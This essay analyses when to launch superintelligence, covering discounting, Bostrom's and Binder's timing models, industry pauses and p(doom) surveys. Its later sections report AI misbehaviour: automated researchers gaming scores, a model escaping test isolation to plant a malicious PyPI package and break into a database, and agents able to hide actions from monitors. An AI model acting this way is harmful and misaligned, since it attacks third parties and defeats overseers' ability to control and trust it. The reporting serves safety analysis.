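If life after a successful launch is longer but no better, the only benefit in the first few years is a lower chance of dying. Most of the benefit comes centuries later, so discounting reduces it. A failed launch would take away the years just ahead, which discounting barely reduces. An impatient person therefore has less to gain from the launch than a patient one and nearly as much to lose, so they should wait longer.

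If life after a successful launch is much better, the benefit starts immediately, so each year of waiting is a year of ordinary life instead of a better one. This matters more to people who discount the future more heavily. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, discounting favors an earlier launch once life after success is about 1.2 times as good as it is now, but if the risk falls by 1 percent a year, life would have to become about 3.4 times as good.

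People may discount their own futures as they please, but discounting other people's is harder to defend. Houlden notes that the White House had recently endorsed a rate of 2 percent for public decisions, and that Britain uses 3.5 percent for the first 30 years of a project. A government that discounted lives at 2 percent a year would treat one death today as about as bad as 20,000 deaths 500 years from now. Some discounting of money makes sense because later generations will probably be richer, but that isn't a reason to think their lives matter less.

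### Whether future generations count

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimates how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own. If each star supported ten billion people, about 10²³ could live there at a time. Each second of delay in settling it would then mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. His estimate is far larger if computers can run simulated minds.

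Bostrom concludes that this argument favors safety over speed, even though it sounds like a case for developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would waste only a tiny part of what they offer, while extinction would waste all of it. If civilization could last a billion years, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years, or 1 percent of that time. On this impersonal view, anyone who wants to maximize expected value should put safety first and hardly worry about speed.

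Suppose a ten-year delay would lower the risk of extinction at launch from 20 percent to 19 percent. On the impersonal view, the benefit of the lower risk is about a million times as large as the loss from the delay. On the person-affecting view, the loss is much larger than the benefit. If superintelligence would prevent the 62 million deaths that happen each year, waiting a decade would mean roughly 500 million additional deaths in expectation, while the lower risk would save only about 80 million of the people alive today. People who agree on all these facts can therefore make opposite choices, depending on which view they hold.

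The person-affecting view leaves out future people because the decision about when to launch superintelligence can't make them worse off. Any decision that large will change who meets whom and when they have children, so different people will be alive in 2150 depending on the choice. Those people wouldn't have existed if the choice had been different.

Bostrom recognized in 2003 that this view leads to a different conclusion. If nobody alive today will benefit from settling space, each of them would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. He called this a large disaster, but roughly comparable to poverty, hunger and disease. If some of them might live long enough to benefit, someone who holds this view has to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that they die of old age first. Bostrom works out that balance in his 2026 paper.

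Both views have consequences that are hard to accept. On the impersonal view, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years, so reducing it by one in a million would be worth delaying superintelligence for 1,000 years. Everyone alive today would die in the meantime, along with dozens of later generations. On the person-affecting view, there is nothing wrong with burying waste that will poison people in 300 years, as long as burying it also changes which people exist then. Many people probably hold a mixture of the two views, on which future generations count for something but don't outweigh everyone alive.

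The impersonal view also doesn't support a permanent ban on superintelligence. If humanity could never reach the stars without superintelligence, such a ban would itself be an existential catastrophe. So the view supports building it late and safely, unless people could get most of the same future without it.

Jones finds something similar when he gives more weight to the future. With a curvature of 2, the break-even risk for a singularity that doesn't lengthen lives falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. But if AI also halves the death rate, the break-even risk rises from 30.4 to 91.2 percent, because every later generation gets the longer lives too. Much of this rise comes from assuming that the birth rate stays the same, so that lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, Jones gets a break-even risk of 50 percent. Both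 figures compare launching with never launching, so they aren't a reason to hurry if a later launch would be safer.

### Thorstad's objection

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that pessimism about existential risk makes preventing it less valuable. The value of surviving this century depends on how long humanity will last afterward, and someone who thinks the danger is high now may have to accept that it will stay high, which would shorten that expected future.

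Suppose humanity has a 20 percent chance of going extinct in every century. On average it would survive four more centuries, or five if it were certain to survive this one. Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a hundredth of five centuries, or five years. If the risk is 2 percent in every century, a one-point reduction is worth 50 years. Bostrom's figure of 10 million years requires the risk after this century to be around one in ten million per century.

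Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, adds that advocates often overlook these later dangers. They also treat a cut in this century's risk as a cut in the total risk over all time, which is far harder to achieve. And they neglect how population size may change. A civilization with room for 10²³ people may have far fewer if its members don't want many children.

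The usual reply is that we live in a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level. Someone who puts the risk this century at 20 percent could then still expect an enormous future if humanity survives the century. Thorstad (2022) doubts this in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, saying that the arguments that don't appeal to AI are too weak to support such a large drop in risk.

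One could still argue that AI itself would lower the risk. An aligned superintelligence might stop wars and engineered pandemics, and having a trustworthy system already in place would make later AI systems less dangerous. This is speculative, but even a 1 percent chance that the risk falls as low as Bostrom's figure requires would make one percentage point of survival worth about 100,000 years. But nearly all of that value comes from one unlikely possibility, for which there is little evidence.

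The reply also makes superintelligence more attractive. Suppose the risk of extinction is 5 percent per century without superintelligence and 0.1 percent per century after a successful launch. Humanity could then expect about 19 more centuries without it and 999 after a successful launch, so launching is better than never launching if the risk at launch is below 98 percent. This is Bostrom's surgery argument applied to humanity as a whole, but it leaves much more time for preparation. Waiting a century would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk at launch from 20 percent to below about 16 percent.

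Thorstad's objection doesn't affect the argument that Shulman and Thornley base on the interests of people alive today, because a catastrophe would cut those people's lives short even if humanity wouldn't have lasted much longer anyway.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Economists estimate curvature from how people save, buy insurance and choose between risky options. But these choices involve ordinary incomes, and nobody has lived with 55 times as much as an average American in a world where everyone else has it too. It may be more useful to find out whether AI can lengthen lives. In Jones's model with a γ of 3, longer lives raise the break-even risk from 1.9 to 26.5 percent, and medical research will provide evidence about whether AI can deliver them well before anyone has to judge the value of infinite wealth.

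Surveys could also measure how impatient people are and how many years of their own lives they would give up so that humanity continues. But whether a government should discount the lives of people who can't answer the survey is an ethical question that data on preferences wouldn't settle.

Thorstad and his critics disagree mainly about how dangerous later centuries will be, which is a factual question, but nobody can check the answer in time. Whether those centuries count at all is an ethical question. Jones's model, for example, treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. He notes that many people disagree, and their disagreement doesn't depend on new data.

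Both views support the same decision in some cases. A one-year delay that lowers the risk from 20 percent to 19 percent would, on average, save more people alive today than would die because of the delay, and on the impersonal view the loss from waiting a year is trivial. People who will never agree about future generations could therefore agree on that delay, provided it really does lower the risk by a percentage point.

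## Whether delay and spending make AI safer

If a delay doesn't reduce the risk, its only effect is more deaths, however large the risk is. Two people with the same p(doom) and values can therefore disagree about whether to wait because they disagree about how much a year of work would reduce the risk. The same problem applies to money, since Jones had to assume how much of the risk spending a year's GDP would remove.

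### A rule for when to stop waiting

Bostrom turns the question into a rule. His timing model keeps the mortality hazards m₀ and m₁ from before and after a successful launch, and a failed launch still kills everyone. Let P be the chance that a launch today would fail. Safety work lowers it at a rate of k a year, so after t years a starting risk of p₀ has become

P = p₀e^(−kt).

Here k is the continuous rate of safety progress. The risk falls by about 1 percent a year at k = 0.01, about 10 percent at k = 0.1, and 63 percent at k = 1.

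The rule comes from comparing a launch now with a launch slightly later. A successful launch gives people 1/m₁ more years on average, so launching now is worth (1 − P)/m₁ years. Waiting gives people some ordinary life first, at a rate of one year per year, and the falling risk adds another kP/m₁. But people also die at the rate m₀ before the launch, which costs m₀(1 − P)/m₁. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

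1 + kP/m₁ > m₀(1 − P)/m₁.

Multiplying by m₁ and collecting the terms in P gives P(m₀ + k) > m₀ − m₁. So people should wait while the risk is higher than

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

and launch once it falls to that level.

Bostrom's figures are m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. Suppose k is 0.1. At a risk of 30 percent, waiting gains 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 × 1,400, or 43 years of life expectancy per year of delay, and loses 0.7 × 1,400/40, or 24.5. At a risk of 10 percent, it gains only 15 and loses 31.5. The two sides balance at about 19 percent. The next table gives the launch point and the best wait for three rates of progress, worked out here from his formula:

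| Rate of safety progress (k) | Launch once the risk falls to | Wait from 10% | Wait from 30% | Wait from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69% | none | none | 26 years |
| 0.1 | 19% | none | 4.3 years | 15 years |
| 1 | 2.4% | 1.4 years | 2.5 years | 3.6 years |

If the risk starts at 30 percent, the wait is shorter when progress is either very slow or very fast. When progress is very slow, a year of waiting removes almost none of the risk while one person in 40 dies, so there is no point in waiting. When it is very fast, the risk soon falls so low that waiting longer would gain little. The longest wait is about five years, when k is around 0.17.

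If k is zero, the launch point is 97.1 percent, the same as the break-even risk for launching now instead of never.

Bostrom's tables of delays show the same pattern. In his model, if the starting risk is low, it is best to launch immediately unless safety progress is exceptionally fast, in which case the best delay is perhaps a couple of months. At higher risks the best delay is usually a single-digit number of years. It gets much longer only if the starting risk is very high and progress is fairly slow.

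Under the same rule, more spending can lengthen the best delay at first. If extra money doubled k from 0.1 to 0.2, the best wait from a starting risk of 30 percent would rise from 4.3 to 5.1 years, because each year would achieve more. The risk at launch would fall from 19 to 11 percent. Further doublings of k would eventually shorten the wait, so a person who is impatient for superintelligence has a reason to want very well-funded safety research.

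### How fast safety has to improve

Most people have a p(doom) but no k. Solving the rule for k tells them how much progress they would have to expect before any delay is worthwhile:

k > (m₀ − m₁)/P − m₀.

The answer depends on how many people die while waiting, and Bostrom's hazard of 2.5 percent a year overstates today's death rate of about 0.78 percent. The table uses both figures and converts k into the share of the risk that a year of work has to remove:

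| Risk if someone launches today | Share to remove per year, with Bostrom's hazard | Share to remove per year, with today's death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 50% |
| 5% | 37% | 12% |
| 10% | 20% | 6% |
| 20% | 9% | 3% |
| 30% | 5% | 2% |

For short delays, the right-hand column is the better guide. Someone with a p(doom) of 20 percent should want to wait if a year of work removes even 3 percent of the risk, while someone who agrees with Pope and Belrose's 1 percent should wait only if a year would cut the risk in half. So on the person-affecting view, a low p(doom) is a reason to hurry. But 50 percent is not a special threshold, and someone at 10 or 20 percent needs only modest safety progress to favor a delay.

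Today's death rate also lengthens the best delay. When k is 0.1 and the starting risk is 30 percent, the delay grows from about four years to more than ten, even after accounting for death rates rising with age.

### Binder's earlier model

Bostrom cites a simpler model that Damon Binder published in 2021. Binder looks for the launch date that gives humanity as a whole the best chance of surviving, and he doesn't count individual deaths along the way. Waiting still has a cost, because something else might drive humanity extinct first. If h is the yearly chance of that, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

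h/(h + k).

This has nearly the same form as Bostrom's rule, but the hazard is much smaller. In Binder's example, the background extinction risk is 0.1 percent a year and the launch risk falls by about 10 percent a year. Humanity should then launch when the launch risk reaches about 1 percent, whereas Bostrom's rule allows launch at 19 percent. From a starting risk of 30 percent, it would take 34 years to reach 1 percent, compared with four to reach 19 percent. Most of the difference comes from whose survival each model counts, so better estimates of k won't remove it.

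Binder's model doesn't support waiting forever. If humanity faces a constant background risk, it will eventually go extinct, and even a bad gamble on superintelligence is better than that.

Binder also worries about people who mainly want to save themselves. A government that fears a nuclear attack might put its own chance of destruction at 1 percent a year. By the same formula, it would launch an AI at a 9 percent risk of catastrophe, far too early for everyone else. Binder concludes that publishing a new safety technique could backfire, because if it cuts the risk from 12 to 6 percent, the government may decide to launch.

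This is possible, but his own assumptions weaken it. If the risk was falling by 10 percent a year anyway, the government would have launched about three years later at a 9 percent risk, which is worse than launching now at 6 percent. The technique does harm only if other countries would have used those three years to stop the launch or make it much safer.

### Pausing just before the launch

A constant k is convenient but unrealistic. Bostrom expects safety research to go faster once researchers have the dangerous system itself to study, because until then they can only guess how it will work. In his more elaborate model, progress is very rapid for the first weeks or months after that point and fast for the next year or so, then slows as the easy problems run out. He sums up the implication as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": the best plan is often to pause for a few months or a few years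 once the system exists, and it can even be worth hurrying to reach that point.

A late pause also gives developers time to test their systems. Bostrom imagines that the starting risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, and that developers test the system each time their work has removed another fifth of the risk. The system's chance of failing a test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. The average risk just before the first test is 40 percent. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24 percent, and a failure raises it to about 64 percent. Developers should therefore decide in advance how they will respond to each result, instead of fixing a launch date. In his model, developers launch early if their systems keep passing and wait if the systems keep failing.

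Bostrom acknowledges that such tests are useful only if the people in charge let the results change their plans. The tests also can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk, a difference many people in this debate care about.

Another weakness of the plan is that it assumes researchers can safely study a finished but unreleased system. In 2026 several AI systems did damage while developers were still testing them. If a system can escape during the pause, the period of rapid safety progress is itself dangerous, and there is less reason to try to reach it quickly.

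### What automated research has achieved

Nobody has measured k, since there have been no AI catastrophes to count. The best available evidence is about smaller failures. Anthropic's experiment *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) started from the question of whether alignment can keep up when AI models help to build their successors. Four months later, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, investigated whether AI could also do some of the alignment work.

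The researchers chose ten kinds of AI failure that existing tests can score, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes, looked at the score and started again. A separate program did the scoring, so the copies never saw the test questions. It also rejected any method that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

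The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on tests whose scores the copies hadn't been trying to improve, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For deception, they closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, according to Anthropic's summary, while human researchers closed 20 percent.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures they covered. But the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing how they performed, and the automated figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The cost difference may matter more. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour and a human $150, so the same money could now buy much more of this kind of research.

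In two further comparisons on sycophancy, the complete system closed only 23 and 29 percent of the gap, so the 85 percent figure doesn't hold for every failure.

In another part of the study, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In around 60 hours, it raised the early version's alignment score on an automated audit to 65 percent. The version Anthropic released, after full alignment training, scored 72 percent. This somewhat supports Pope and Belrose's hope that each generation of AI can help control the next, although the two models were very close in ability.

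Chen and colleagues caught the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the automated researchers reran the same method to try to score higher by chance. No cheating method was among the reported results, but the automated researchers weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and a system that tried harder might succeed.

The study's biggest limitation is that it covers only failures that researchers can already measure. Chen and colleagues worry that the harder ones may appear only when an AI works alone for days. Each experiment would then take much longer, and alignment might improve more slowly than capability. k could be very high if a catastrophe would come from failures like the ten in the study, but these results are weak evidence about k if it would come from something no test covers yet.

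### What the 2026 incidents add

The year's accidents came from failures that the tests had missed. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, there were four incidents in which Anthropic's models got into other organizations' computer systems during security exercises. Anthropic found that the models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. It kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. The model still attacked when Anthropic edited the record to make the evidence clearer, and it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

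Anthropic then recreated the situation as a test. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30 percent. A k of 1 would produce a drop of that size in a year. But Mythos 5 was unusually reckless, so some of the improvement may just be a return to normal. The newer models also acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true, so nobody knows how they would behave in a real one.

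Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal how severe the problem was. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the PyPI attack because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as fake. OpenAI has also said that the reasoning of its model Astra had become harder to monitor. The waiting rule depends on this kind of monitoring, because under the rule people launch when P falls to a certain level. If a model learns to hide its failures, P will seem to have fallen when it hasn't.

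Encouragingly, Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to its training made biased reasoning less common, and that its new live monitors reliably catch this sort of attack. It also says the incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated from the internet. Isolating them is fairly ordinary engineering, and both more time and more money can help developers do it.

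### Whether a slowdown would hold

Even if another year of work would make AI much safer, somebody would have to get the world to wait. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, which would make a slowdown possible without committing anyone to one.

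Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other on September 12. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for an extra year or two. If the risk starts at 20 percent, a two-year delay that lowered it to about 18.7 percent would save more of the people alive today than would die because of it. So the delay Amodei requested could be worthwhile without spectacular progress, but only if the companies use the time for safety and their competitors wait too.

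*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes why that is difficult. The companies compete with each other and with foreign rivals, they want to make money, and President Trump opposed the idea. His administration doesn't want the United States to lose its lead over China.

Companies have nevertheless paused for short periods. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their test environments, fixed the flaws the agents found, and resumed training on October 1. Less than a month was therefore enough to remove some weaknesses, but those fixes don't show whether the models had become less likely to try to break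 out.

Three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, reported other weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. AI agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this.

Anthropic tried a longer pause. In a November 30 essay, Amodei announced that the company would delay the main training run for its next flagship model from November to January. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that no accident prompted the delay and that Amodei was prepared to extend it. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were following.

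At a k of 0.1, six weeks of work would lower a 20 percent risk only to about 19.8 percent. Moving the staff could matter more than the delay, because it might raise k for years. Anthropic also kept smaller experiments going, and Amodei acknowledged that these would make up for some of the lost time. This makes the pause less of a burden on the company but also shortens the effective delay.

By December no government had made any of this a rule. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown, although the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Amodei now wanted Congress to consider a compulsory pause of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. This is close to when Bostrom thinks a pause achieves most, because researchers would already have the new model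 to study.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies could afford to follow the rules and startups couldn't. He may be right about who would bear the cost, but whether a pause would lower the risk is a separate question. Exempting small companies would reduce the burden on startups, though Axios notes that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify.

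### How a pause could backfire

Suppose the leading company has a three-month lead and could launch at a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, while its closest rival would launch at 20 percent. The leader can use its three months to make the system safer. If it waits any longer, the rival launches first and everyone faces the 20 percent risk. Bostrom likes this kind of pause because it needs no new regulator and can't last forever. But he thinks today's leader is only a few months ahead, which limits how much safer it can make its system alone.

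Government action could produce a longer pause, but Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways for such efforts to go wrong. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Work could move to secret projects or less careful countries. An exemption for national security could push AI into the military, where fewer outsiders can check it. A temporary pause could also become a permanent ban.

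He also warns that faster chips and better algorithms could accumulate during a pause and cause a sudden jump in AI abilities when the pause ends. The smaller experiments that Anthropic kept running are a mild example of how this could happen. A jump would especially undermine the optimism of people like Shah, which depends on AI improving gradually.

These are good reasons to design a pause carefully but weaker reasons to reject every pause, since Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these failures is. Some of them would also arise only under very different kinds of pause. A ban that becomes permanent has to be strict and worldwide, while work can move abroad only if the rules don't apply there. A 60-day wait before using a new model has little chance of becoming a permanent ban, but a company could easily evade it if nobody checks.

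Bostrom thinks a short agreement between the United States and China might be practical if the two were level in AI development and neither could safely pause alone. Both would suspend large training runs for a fixed time, and inspectors could confirm that their biggest data centers were idle. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools of this kind.

### Measurements that could settle the matter

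Developers could estimate part of k by giving the same secret tests to each new generation of models. They would need to compare models of similar ability, since a weak model may behave well only because it can't do much harm. If the rate of severely harmful actions halved every year at a fixed level of ability, k for those failures would be about 0.7. If the rate kept rising as models became more capable, waiting would help only if it also held back their capabilities.

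Another useful figure is the share of serious failures that pre-release tests catch. Outside researchers could train hidden flaws into models and see how many a company's usual tests find. They could then have automated researchers fix the known failures and check whether this also reduces the hidden ones. That would show whether results like those of Chen and colleagues extend to problems nobody is measuring.

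Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 employees is a natural experiment in whether spending improves safety. If the company published its rates of escapes, cheating and missed warnings before and after the move, outsiders could estimate how much the extra staff had improved safety. Comparing Anthropic with a company that made no such change would help separate the effect of the staff from general progress.

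The effect of a pause on competitors is easier to observe. Evaluators can track how far each company is behind the leader and whether the gap closes while the leader waits. If Anthropic's rivals release more capable models in January and spend nothing extra on safety, its six-week pause will have changed who is ahead without making the first superintelligence any safer. If its rivals also slow down, a longer pause will look more realistic.

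## Whether the published probabilities can guide a decision

The rules for precautions, launches and delays all need a probability of catastrophe. Several groups have asked large numbers of researchers and forecasters to estimate it. The median estimates for the worst outcomes are mostly 10 percent or lower, but individual estimates range from zero to nearly 100 percent. Critics say nobody should base policy on estimates that vary this much for an event that has never happened.

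### What the surveys asked

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, the research group that interviewed Shah. Its October 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), covered 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Some were asked for the probability that future AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who got this wording gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

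In another question, participants divided 100 percent among five possible long-run effects of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that the worst option, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", again got a median of 5 percent, but a mean of only 9 percent.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that the median answer to the extinction question doubled to 10 percent, while the mean rose only to 18.3 percent. About 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent.

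A small change of opinion among respondents near the middle was enough to double the median, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. When 51 percent of them give 10 percent or more, the median is 10, but if slightly fewer had done so, it would have dropped to the next round number, probably 5. Grace and colleagues found that in 2023 the share who gave at least 10 percent was already between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording of the question.

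In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked 169 forecasters and experts how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Its panels include superforecasters, people with an excellent record on questions that have already been settled. The highest median in any group was 4.75 percent, from general experts on existential risk (Shendruk, *Stop trusting the extinction math*, 2026).

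In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a newer panel about a less extreme event, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. Its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, gives separate answers for a world where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

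AI systems now make such forecasts too. In a September 2026 column for the Financial Times, the economist Tim Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters predict disasters of various sizes. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, a 2026 paper by a separate team, reports how 241 language models answered the AI Impacts question. Ninety percent of the answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. These answers vary far less than those of human experts, but the models probably learned from much of the same text, including reports of the human surveys. The similarity of their answers is therefore weak evidence that 10 percent is right.

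| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Same | None | 10% |
| Existential risk experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 4.75% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | Same | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 1% / 5% / 10% |
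| AI forecasters, 2026 | AI kills about a billion people | 2030 / 2050 | under 0.5% / under 5% |
| 241 language models, 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% |

Another figure of 10 percent refers to something much milder. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. According to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, so a computer failure that killed no one could qualify if it was expensive enough. The researchers also warned against adding up the 18 probabilities, because the categories overlap.

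### What individuals say

The estimate that got the most attention in 2026 came from Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic. In September he put the chance of AI killing all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10 percent. The same week, his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned and said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade (2030).

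People soon mixed up the two deadlines. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Hubinger correctly in the article but changes his wording to "this decade" in the summary at the top. Shendruk changes it to "by 2030". The 10 percent risk by 2030 that The Irish Times asked about may have the same origin. The difference matters because a 10 percent risk spread evenly over ten years is only a little over 4 percent by the end of 2030.

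Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton's range of 10 to 20 percent is for extinction within three decades. Harford reports that Hinton more recently called 10 percent "not unreasonable" but added that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate. Nate Soares told an interviewer that there is a more than 50 percent chance that humans don't have another decade, and Business Today reports that he hasn't paid into his retirement account for about ten years.

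Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker who comments on AI news, is at the other extreme. He told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, that his p(doom) was probably 0 percent, with "maybe 5% on the high end". Shapira summarizes Narayanan's position for 2050 as "literally zero". Narayanan thinks competition will keep any one AI from dominating the future, because data centers take time and money to build.

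Narayanan's argument supports a low number better than it supports zero. No evidence can raise a probability of zero, so someone who really assigned zero would have to ignore even the strongest evidence of danger. He also gives a 5 percent chance that people will have replaced every human body with silicon by 2050, which he evidently doesn't count as doom, though other people would.

Lila Ibrahim, the chief AI readiness officer at Google DeepMind, says only that the probability of AI catastrophe is "not zero", and that anything more precise would be guessing. She still signed the 2023 statement that called reducing extinction risk from AI a global priority, so she evidently didn't think she needed a precise number to support action.

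### Why experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how much they agreed with nine statements about AI risk. The answers formed two clusters. Some experts saw future AI as a controllable tool, thought people could switch it off if it misbehaved, and wanted to build AGI fairly soon. Others saw it as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself and were more cautious.

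The least worried experts also knew the least about AI safety research. Of the whole sample, 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The most worried experts knew slightly less about practical machine learning. Field concludes that safety researchers should start by explaining their basic concepts better.

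That may help, but the causation could also be reversed. People who find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it, and those who find it silly stop early. The sample was also small and uneven. Only about 10 percent of the people Field contacted replied, and about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship program.

The clusters make it hard to get a reliable number by averaging. Averaging works well when people make independent mistakes, because guesses that are too high offset guesses that are too low. If experts in each camp rely on the same few arguments, their mistakes may not cancel. A median of 10 percent then roughly reflects how many people are in each camp, but not which camp is right.

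The wording of a survey can also hide how people rank their worries. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that their answers differed greatly from the warnings about extinction. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts results, since a researcher can worry more about misinformation and still put the probability of extinction at 5 percent.

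### The case against relying on these numbers

Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Weather forecasters have physics and long historical records, and a century of safety data gives the odds of dying in a plane crash, but no such record exists for extinction by AI. She quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote in an earlier essay that people forecasting extinction "aren't drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches better than anyone else's.

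There is no base rate for the whole event, but there is some evidence about the steps toward it. Developers can test whether their models deceive people, and the incidents of 2026 are evidence about whether models break out of test environments. Biologists know a lot about how hard it is to make a virus. In *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that the whole process collapses if one part is out of place. This kind of evidence can raise or lower an estimate, though it can't show whether the probability is 2 percent or 20 percent.

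Finding out who was right is also nearly impossible. Harford explains that the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested forecasts by tying each to an objective measure and a deadline, then waiting. If a forecast that everyone will die comes true, nobody will be left to score it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that claims resemble religious arguments when nobody can prove or disprove them.

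Survival would also be weak evidence about which forecast was right. Suppose someone thinks two forecasters are equally likely to be right, one who gives a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade and another who gives 0.1 percent. If the decade passes safely, their confidence in the first should fall only from 50 to about 47 percent, because the first had given survival a 90 percent chance and the second 99.9 percent. Shendruk's observation that religious predictions of the end have been wrong every time is weak evidence too, because if one had been right, nobody would be here to count it.

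Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to score. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62 percent chance by 2050, and an even chance of happening by 2035 if it happens at all. That implies roughly a 31 percent chance by 2035, so we can start testing the forecasts fairly soon. But a good record on smaller disasters wouldn't prove that someone can predict extinction, because extinction would require much more capable systems than any that had caused those disasters.

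There are already reasons to distrust experts' predictions about AI. In the December 2024 survey, the researchers expected an even chance of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the answer was 2098. The questions aren't identical, but a 56-year gap between such similar events is hard to defend. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods replies that the extinction answers are more stable, because three of four differently worded questions in 2023 got a median of 5 percent and the fourth got 10 percent. That consistency suggests the surveys capture what researchers believe, but it isn't evidence that their beliefs are accurate.

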